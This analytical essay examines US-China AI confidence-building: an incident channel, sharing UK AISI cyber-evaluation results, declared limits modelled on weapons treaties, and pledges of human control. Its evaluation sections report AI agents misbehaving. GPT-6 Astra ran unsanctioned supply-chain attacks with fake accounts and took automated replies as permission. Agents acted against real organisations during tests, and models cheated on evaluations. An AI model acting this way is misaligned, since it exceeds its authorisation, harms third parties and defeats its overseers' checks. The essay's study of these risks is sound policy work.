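Older confidence-building measures have also had problems. The last section suggested that most governments that skip their declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are probably short of staff, but Puscas considers lack of willingness the bigger and more persistent obstacle. Puscas adds that states sometimes submit wrong information only because they were hurried or their agencies did not coordinate. In outer space, governments spent so long arguing about how to carry out agreed measures that satellite companies began writing their own good practice to protect their investments. AI companies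 could do the same, but their code would not bind the ministries that a rival state worries about.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to US restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

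Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and in July Reuters reported plans for AI talks in September, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks on 20 September, a few days before Xi came to Washington. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and described them as part of consultations on the economy and trade. The officials who opened the AI talks were therefore those responsible for tariffs, whereas talks between armed forces worried about each other's weapons would have had a different delegation.

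According to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC he hoped the hotline would help the two governments start to agree on the main dangers. These included runaway AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and non-state actors online. He said OpenAI's management, not "a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

After the summit, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed.

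| | Chinese foreign ministry | White House |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | A "China-US AI Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| The channel | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |
| The next meeting | In November | By November |

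The Chinese wording is quoted from The Straits Times, and the American wording comes from the fact sheet reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not. Otherwise the two versions match closely, mainly because neither promises much. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

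In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but he did not define a serious incident.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump later said that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of his NBC interview. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI. The day after the meeting, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but none of the written statements released after the talks included it, according to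 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November and that officials were still working out the agenda and the list of participants. Up to the Shenzhen summit, the dialogue had produced one session, a decision to open a channel and a date for the next meeting.

### What each side doubts

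Beijing has publicly welcomed the talks, and its officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

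Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected further American restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. People in Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from these restrictions than from the dialogue, because the restrictions harmed China, while the United States gave up nothing by talking.

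In September 2026 the Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. In 2013, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to share lists of their national terms for cyber security, because they thought misunderstandings could arise without common language. But delegates at UNIDIR's workshop pointed out that states had developed CBMs for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon was. A general vocabulary could probably wait, but an alert channel needs a definition of "incident" so that the officials on duty know when to call.

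American doubts are mostly about how much cooperation with China is possible. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire still thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

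Other specialists VOA interviewed discussed how the two governments could notify each other of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

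### Accident or attack?

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow connected two governments that each thought the other might destroy it. They used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 without either having to believe the other was benign. A hostile state also wants to avoid a war that starts by mistake, at a moment it did not choose. It will therefore join an incident channel as readily as a benign state, so other states learn almost nothing about its plans when it joins. This is also why rivals can agree on such a channel when they can agree on little else.

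The value of a notice about a particular incident depends on when it arrives and what it contains. Suppose state B finds an AI agent in its electricity grid's computers. The agent came from a company in state A, and B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely.

In the first case, A warns B before B has noticed anything, and includes the access details B needs to shut the agent out. An attacker that did this would ruin its own operation. If 60% of governments whose agents had escaped by accident would send such a warning, but only 5% of attackers would, the warning raises B's estimate of the chance that the escape was an accident from 50% to about 92%.

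In the second case, A explains itself only after B has found the agent and complained. At that point, nearly any government would call it an accident. If 90% of innocent governments and 70% of attackers would say so, B's estimate of the chance that it was an accident rises only from 50% to about 56%. An attacker's excuse may even be more believable than before, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone in Washington ordering it.

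Once states agree on a channel, the absence of a warning also becomes evidence. With the figures from the first case, B's estimate of the probability that the intrusion was an accident drops to about 30% if no early warning arrives. But an innocent government may send no warning only because a company has not told it about the incident, so the channel could occasionally make an accident look more like an attack. Triolo's domestic reporting system would reduce that danger.

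An explanation given after serious harm may not persuade anybody. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. Iran's government called the attack deliberate, and it had no way to check how the crew had made its decision. Shoker and colleagues use the case to show how people and automated systems can fail together. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian but deferred to the cruiser's more advanced system. Logs showing what instructions an AI agent received, and from whom, would be better evidence than an official's word, provided that the state presenting them could not have edited them first.

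Even a convincing notice gives B little evidence about the four claims. When A reports that a company's agent got into a hospital network by accident, the notice reassures B about that incident but also reveals that a model in A can get into hospital networks. If the model was unreleased, B has learned of a system it did not know existed, which weakens A's claim to have declared everything. Governments therefore have a reason to keep quiet about the incidents a rival would most want to hear about. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

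## What do shared evaluation results tell a rival?

Besides using an incident channel to report what has already gone wrong, governments could tell each other beforehand what their models can do. They could share the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The exchange that Bessent described in November concerned testing practice and included no promise to share results. But companies and government institutes already publish many results, which rival governments can read.

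### How an evaluation works

Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 is about cyberattacks and comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. AISI uses two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it must attack a whole simulated network, which takes dozens of steps across many machines.

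The testers give the model a goal, software for running commands, and a limit on tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. They run each task several times and count the successes. They also time human experts on some tasks, so they can describe a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take an expert. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, could complete four out of five tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble AISI's own.

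One of the ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

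AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had done so.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
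| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

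A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability. Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI allows far fewer tokens on its shorter tasks, because without that cap the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

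Small samples add to the uncertainty. A model that would succeed a quarter of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that it can't do the task. Even a low success rate may not reassure a rival. If a model succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost 168 dollars. Against a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

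Results also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, a year-old result would understate the length of task the newest models could complete by a factor of almost six. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. By December the same model had solved AISI's hardened range in every completed run. The targets were different, so the findings don't conflict, but anyone who had relied on the first would have underestimated the model.

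AISI treats its December result as a minimum. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". Better tools, a larger budget or a human to steer the agent could improve the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

But the least a model can do in a test may be more than it can do against a real target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made Zero Energy easier than a real target. It had no security team, its software lacked recent patches, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' defences. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal servers from outside without first breaking into the machines in between. AISI's index of its work reports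 that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating that testers miss would make a score too high. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defence, cautioned that the December result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### What ability says about purpose

A score on these tests doesn't show why a state or company built the model. The skill that lets Astra break into a network also lets a defender find the vulnerability first, and AISI calls such abilities "dual use". If benign and hostile states are equally likely to have a model that scores so well, then by Bayes' rule, a high score for state A's model should leave state B's estimate of A's intentions unchanged.

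B may still act differently. In the earlier example, where a weapons programme could do B 100 units of harm, B would relax only if it put the chance of such a programme below one in twenty. If a published result convinces B that the harm could be 200 units, the threshold drops to one in forty. A then has to bring B's estimate below half the earlier threshold, even though A has given no sign of hostility. If a low score convinces B that the harm could be only 50 units, the threshold rises to one in ten.

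A government that publishes impressive evaluation results to show openness may make its rival more cautious. Publishing them would help only if the rival had already assumed something worse. For example, a rival that believed Astra could get past a capable security team would find AISI's caveats mildly reassuring.

### Warning, reassurance and advertisement

AISI addressed its Mythos Preview results to British organisations and told them to install security updates and control access to their systems. In December the NCSC told them to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. For these readers, a high score is a warning about what criminals may soon be able to do.

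The same score is good publicity for the developer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was so dangerous that the company had started an initiative worth more than 100 million dollars to secure critical software. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on various cyber benchmarks. AISI's test is partial evidence against that charge, because Anthropic didn't run it and Mythos Preview finished a cyber range that no earlier model had. But GPT-5.5 later matched the score of the first version of Mythos Preview on that range, which suggests that the lead was brief.

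To Beijing, the results are evidence about American power. A Chinese official would also want to know who did the testing. According to a UK government factsheet, the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with AISI. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI is independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but China has no reason to regard it as neutral between China and the United States. The official might doubt a low score from AISI but trust a high one, because an ally has little reason to make the United States look threatening.

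OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a precaution can look alarming from outside. OpenAI explains that it rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It gave Astra that rating and at first let only a group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. This looks like restraint in the United States, but from Beijing it looks as if an American company has a powerful means of attack and is choosing who may use it.

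### What Astra did without its classifiers

The December test measured what Astra could do when testers told it to attack, while an earlier test measured what it would attack unasked. In the earlier test, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Another language model simulated the surroundings, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. The testers turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

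In 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests, never did. The targets were open-source projects outside the scope of the task. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra typically invented identities to submit the code and sometimes posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. It often asked permission first, but sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as permission.

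On the ten scenarios most likely to set off the behaviour, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the testers said plainly that anything unlisted was out of bounds. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have acted differently because it had detected signs of a simulation.

This result matters for telling an accident from an attack. The break-in at Hugging Face had already made a claim of accident more believable, and Beijing now has independent test results that also support such a claim. The same results work against the developer's country, because they show that one of its leading companies has built a model it does not fully control.

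### Why safeguards do not reassure a rival state

Model safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules that stop a capable model from being used for harm. OpenAI combines refusals with classifiers that check activity across the system and with later detection of abuse. These safeguards restrict users but not OpenAI, which was able to give AISI a version of Astra with the classifiers off. The US government could ask for such a version too, or run the weights itself if it had them.

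State B is worried about the developer and its government, so it learns more from a test with the safeguards off than from one with them on. When a company offers the public a restricted version of a model and gives selected users a fuller one, as OpenAI did with Astra, the quality of the public version's filters is almost irrelevant to B's fear of state A.

Safeguards still have some diplomatic value. Washington and Beijing both worry about criminals and terrorists, and each would like the other's companies to refuse to help them. Sharing evidence that safeguards work could help with that problem, although the UK government says those on every system AISI has tested can still be bypassed in some way.

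### Who tests with whom

The institutes that test models together mostly belong to friendly governments. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. They published the results of their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

A wider network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a founding member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise that AISI reported in July 2025, members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was meant to improve methods of testing agents, so it focused more on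 making results comparable than on judging any one country's models. Members met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice.

This work on methods matters because, as AISI has shown, raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the whole field appears to improve. Suppose American testers allow 100 million tokens per attempt and Chinese testers allow 2.5 million. Two equally able models would get very different scores, and each government could draw a false conclusion about who was ahead.

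Allies can correct such errors by comparing results. Rivals have so far mostly tested each other's products without the other side's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has evaluated several Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek V3.1 and, later, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's and behind the leading American models.

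In July 2026 CAISI and AISI together tested its successor, Kimi K3, before Moonshot had released the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the study did not name. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. According to the AI news site The Decoder, it never achieved a full exploit, while the American models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

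Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, presented the assessment as proof of an American lead. It gave American officials worried about Chinese hacking some reassurance about one model's present ability. But Washington also published a measure of its own ability to attack. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so Chinese officials could learn from the comparison column that several of these models could produce complete exploits about half the time.

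Chinese institutes test for similar dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of leading models that covered cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and models that copy themselves. It used "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now several generations old, but the assessment still shows Washington what Chinese researchers consider dangerous, which would help the two sides agree on what to test.

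### What open weights let a rival check

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival can test the model without the developer's permission. This gives a suspicious government more control over the test than any other form of transparency. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, so American testers can now run the model on their own computers. They can use as many tokens as they like and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Moonshot cannot see their questions or replace the model partway through a test.

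Open weights could support a claim that an ability is missing. Developers can try to keep a model from gaining a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. AISI studied this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but the effect might not last if someone trains the model further. If A published such a model, B could try to train the missing ability into it and see how much work that took. The result would be better evidence than A's own report of a low score.

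But the check covers only the model that A has published, and open models have lagged behind the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that the gap in cyber ability is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate is based on 70 short tasks, where the gap was about four to five months, and on The Last Ones, where it was about seven. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

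Publishing a model's weights can reveal something about a state's intentions, depending on how good the model is. A state that hoped to exploit an exclusive lead would lose more by giving away its best model than a state that wanted only security. Releasing a model that was clearly ahead of all others could therefore be a separating signal, one that distinguishes the two kinds of state. Releasing a model that trails the leaders by several months is much less informative, because it gives up no lead and may also win customers. China's open releases have mostly been of this second sort, so Washington can learn a lot from them about what Chinese companies can build but little about what Beijing intends.

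Publishing Astra's weights would reassure Beijing that Washington had no monopoly on it, but it would also give the model to every criminal group with enough chips to run it. AISI calls the release of open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since users can strip out the safeguards and share copies freely. Criminal groups may eventually get a model this capable anyway. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of ability during 2027.

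### Methods, results or access

Short of publishing its model's weights, state A can share its test methods with its rival, B, share its results, or let B run the tests. Each option in turn gives B more information but also leaves A more exposed.

| What A shares | What B can learn | What A gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | What A considers dangerous, and how B can test its own models for it | Test material, some of which could help an attacker |
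| Results | A minimum for the abilities and models that A chose to report | How far ahead or behind it is |
| A test by B's experts on A's computers | What those experts can get out of the model in the time they have | Temporary use of the model's abilities |
| Open weights | Whatever B can find with unlimited time and further training | The model, permanently |

Evaluation methods are the easiest thing to exchange, so sharing them reveals the least about a state's intentions. A hostile state would gain as much from better tests as a benign one. Sharing methods is still useful, because neither side can interpret the other's results without them. State A would have to withhold some material, because a good test of whether an AI can help with a biological weapon contains questions that only an expert would know to ask. Those questions, and especially their answers, would help someone build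 the weapon.

A state that shares evaluation results controls which ones its rival sees. Suppose it tests five models and reports only the two with low scores. The rival would be misled even though every reported score is accurate. The state could reduce this problem by promising in advance to publish the results of particular tests at particular times, so that the rival would notice if one were missing. Even then, the rival would have to trust that the state had tried hard to get a high score.

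If B's own experts run the test, they can test the model as hard as they like, and their government is more likely to believe a low score. AISI's work with OpenAI is an example between allies. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, long enough for 12 successful attacks on AISI's range. B would still need proof that the model it tested was the one A actually used. A would probably watch the session, and could learn from B's questions what B feared and how much its experts knew. B would also have access to a dangerous model during the test, and could take home a record of the attacks.

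Running the test on B's computers would hide B's questions from A, but it would also bring a foreign model inside B's laboratory. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an open-source agent in a supposedly isolated environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent supplied by a rival would be more worrying.

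A test can also harm people outside it. During an AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had given them live internet access to download tools and had disabled the classifiers. OpenAI says two of the 19 events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Britain and the United States could resolve this as allies. But if Chinese testers were running an American model when it attacked a hospital in a third country, Washington and Beijing could each blame the other. They would need to agree beforehand who was responsible for the model during the test.

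## How much is a declared limit on research or use worth?

Test results can show a rival what a model can do, but not what its owner will do with it. A declared limit is a public statement by a state or developer that it will not do certain research or allow certain uses. A government can issue one quickly and without admitting inspectors, so governments and companies have issued many. The longest record of whether rivals believe such statements comes from chemical and biological weapons.

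### Bans that depend on purpose

According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise in Article I not to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. Those purposes include preventing disease and protecting people against attack, so the ban is not absolute, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I does not list forbidden microbes. A vaccine company may keep anthrax, and an army may keep it to test its masks.

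The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works the same way. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, suits dual-use materials because it allows civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction, and a flat ban would have hurt ink makers. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, which a list of banned chemicals could not.

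But both treaties ban substances based on their purpose, so proving a breach requires evidence of purpose. Type and quantity provide some evidence. A few grams of anthrax is consistent with a vaccine trial, but several tonnes is not. The chemical treaty also limits each country to one tonne in total of the chemicals on its strictest list, and international inspectors visit declared plants. The biological treaty has no fixed limit and no inspections. NTI notes that a state with a complaint can take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

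Equipment is harder to judge than microbes. When Switzerland reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban on biological weapons covered, the United States objected. It held that the ban applied to items whose design showed that they had no use except in weapons, or that someone intended for weapons. The ICRC remarks that few items would meet these criteria. A general-purpose AI model could never meet the first, because it has other uses.

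The Biological Weapons Convention also does not ban research. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Britain's draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The treaty's ban starts at "development", and an outsider cannot easily see where research ends and development starts.

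A ban on building AI "for weapons" would take the same form as these treaties, but inspectors would have less to measure, because no amount of compute is too large for a peaceful purpose. Training a general model would count as research under almost any definition, so a weapons purpose might become evident only when somebody used the model.

### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The government destroyed its stockpiles, converted the facilities and let American and foreign journalists watch the disposal. The declaration was true, but the Soviet Union still expanded its own programme.

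| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Nixon announces the end of the programme | Some defence officials already think biological weapons pointless beside nuclear ones |
| 1970 to early 1971 | A double agent feeds Soviet intelligence false reports that secret offensive work continues | The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly urges the party leadership to apply genetic engineering to weapons |
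| Mid-1971 | Officials stop the false reports | An edict that year creates Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for weapons work |
| End of 1971 | Destruction of the stockpiles is under way | The Central Committee approves a massive expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the Biological Weapons Convention | Signs it too |
| August 1972 | Shows former weapons buildings to Soviet visitors | The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, calls the visit superficial |

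The dates come from Leitenberg and from Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The two men also co-wrote a 2012 history of the programme. Petrovsky's complaint was not unreasonable, since he saw buildings that the army had left and cancer researchers had barely begun to use. But no tour could have changed the decision, because the Central Committee had approved the expansion about eight months earlier.

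Zilinskas writes that Soviet scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably argued that the United States had closed its military laboratories only to move the work into companies and universities. This was hard to refute because American companies and universities were leading the new biology. A state that shut its military AI laboratories today would face the same suspicion about its commercial ones.

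Soviet officers also read American publications as official statements. In 1970 a US Army college journal printed an article by a doctor about "ethnic weapons", pathogens that would harm only some populations. Zilinskas notes that a similar article in the Soviet Union would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea.

The double agent made matters worse. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used the agent to tell the Soviets that a covert offensive programme continued. Leitenberg says that other agencies did not know and that the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

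A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one such message can lower trust. Suppose a Soviet analyst thought there was a 50% chance that the United States had really stopped. Suppose also that a government that had stopped would destroy its stocks in public 95% of the time, and that a cheating government would do so 60% of the time, since it could keep its laboratories and make new stocks later. Watching the destruction raises the analyst's estimate that the Americans have stopped from 50% to 61%. Then a trusted agent reports that the work continues. If such a report is six times as likely when the work continues as when it has stopped, the estimate falls to 21%. The final estimate is the same if the report comes first.

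Historians agree that the American programme ended and the Soviet one grew, but they are much less sure that the American closure or the false reports had much to do with the Soviet growth. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake by the United States" and think it may have reinforced a belief that Moscow already held, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They make a stronger claim about anthrax, contending that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so, according to Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

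The documents do not settle it. Leitenberg examined Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 and found no mention of the deception, but they date from some fifteen years after the decision. The relevant military archives remain closed. When Zilinskas listed six factors behind the expansion in 2016, the deception was not among them:

- An older weapons programme already had its own institutions and champions.
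- A large civilian biotechnology industry could serve as cover.
- Leading biologists wanted money for genetics and knew that weapons would bring it.
- The armed forces wanted any new technology that the West had.
- Military planners saw uses for the weapons in wars against the United States or China.
- The programme could probably be kept secret.

Only the third involved claims about American work, and the scientists who made those claims had another motive. Colleagues credited Ovchinnikov with saying that nobody would fund ten drugs but one weapon would get full support, though the remark may be apocryphal. On this account, Moscow might well have expanded its programme even if it had believed Nixon completely.

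The renunciation may even have made cheating more attractive. If the Americans had truly stopped, they would be less prepared for new pathogens, and Zilinskas thinks the chance to surprise them was part of the appeal. Soviet scientists went on to create bacteria that resisted several antibiotics and to turn the Marburg virus into a weapon. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight of these were plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, though such a plant holds no forbidden quantity of agent while idle.

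The United States also gave up little. It kept its nuclear arsenal and justified the closure partly on the ground that biological weapons lacked military usefulness. A hostile United States could have given up biological weapons just as readily, so a Soviet analyst who fully believed Washington could still have thought the Americans dangerous. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened the Soviet officials who considered biological weapons useless. That would make it a modest success with part of its audience, though the officials who ran the Soviet programme had reasons to remain unpersuaded.

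### Three statements on human control

Declarations about military AI have so far focused on keeping people in charge of it. The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

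Any competent army would want most of these measures. Even an aggressive state needs weapons that work and that it can switch off, so endorsing the declaration is little evidence of a government's plans. The first version included a specific restraint, human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left it out.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement covers only that decision, which very few people can take, and not the software that informs it. If an AI system gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles and six minutes to respond, he would still be the one to decide. No outsider could check compliance, and a hostile leader would have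 as much reason as a benign one to keep the choice for himself.

The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is far broader and less precise. Its only detailed source is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interview with CNBC, and Bessent described the limit in more than one way. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

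These are three different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part whenever an air-defence system chose which incoming missile to shoot at. Under the last, a general could approve an operation on Monday and leave drones to pick their own targets until Friday. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

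According to Centrum.cz, China's written account contains the general call for human control of AI but no mention of limits on military systems. Beijing could therefore deny that it had accepted any of Bessent's three rules. If a Chinese or American drone chose its own target, the other government would have no agreed text to point to.

A military might follow even a clear rule on human control in form only. An officer who approves a hundred targets in an hour is involved in every decision but has only 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments defined which decisions humans must make. He also said that the Chinese military had sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. That aim gives it a reason to keep human review brief.

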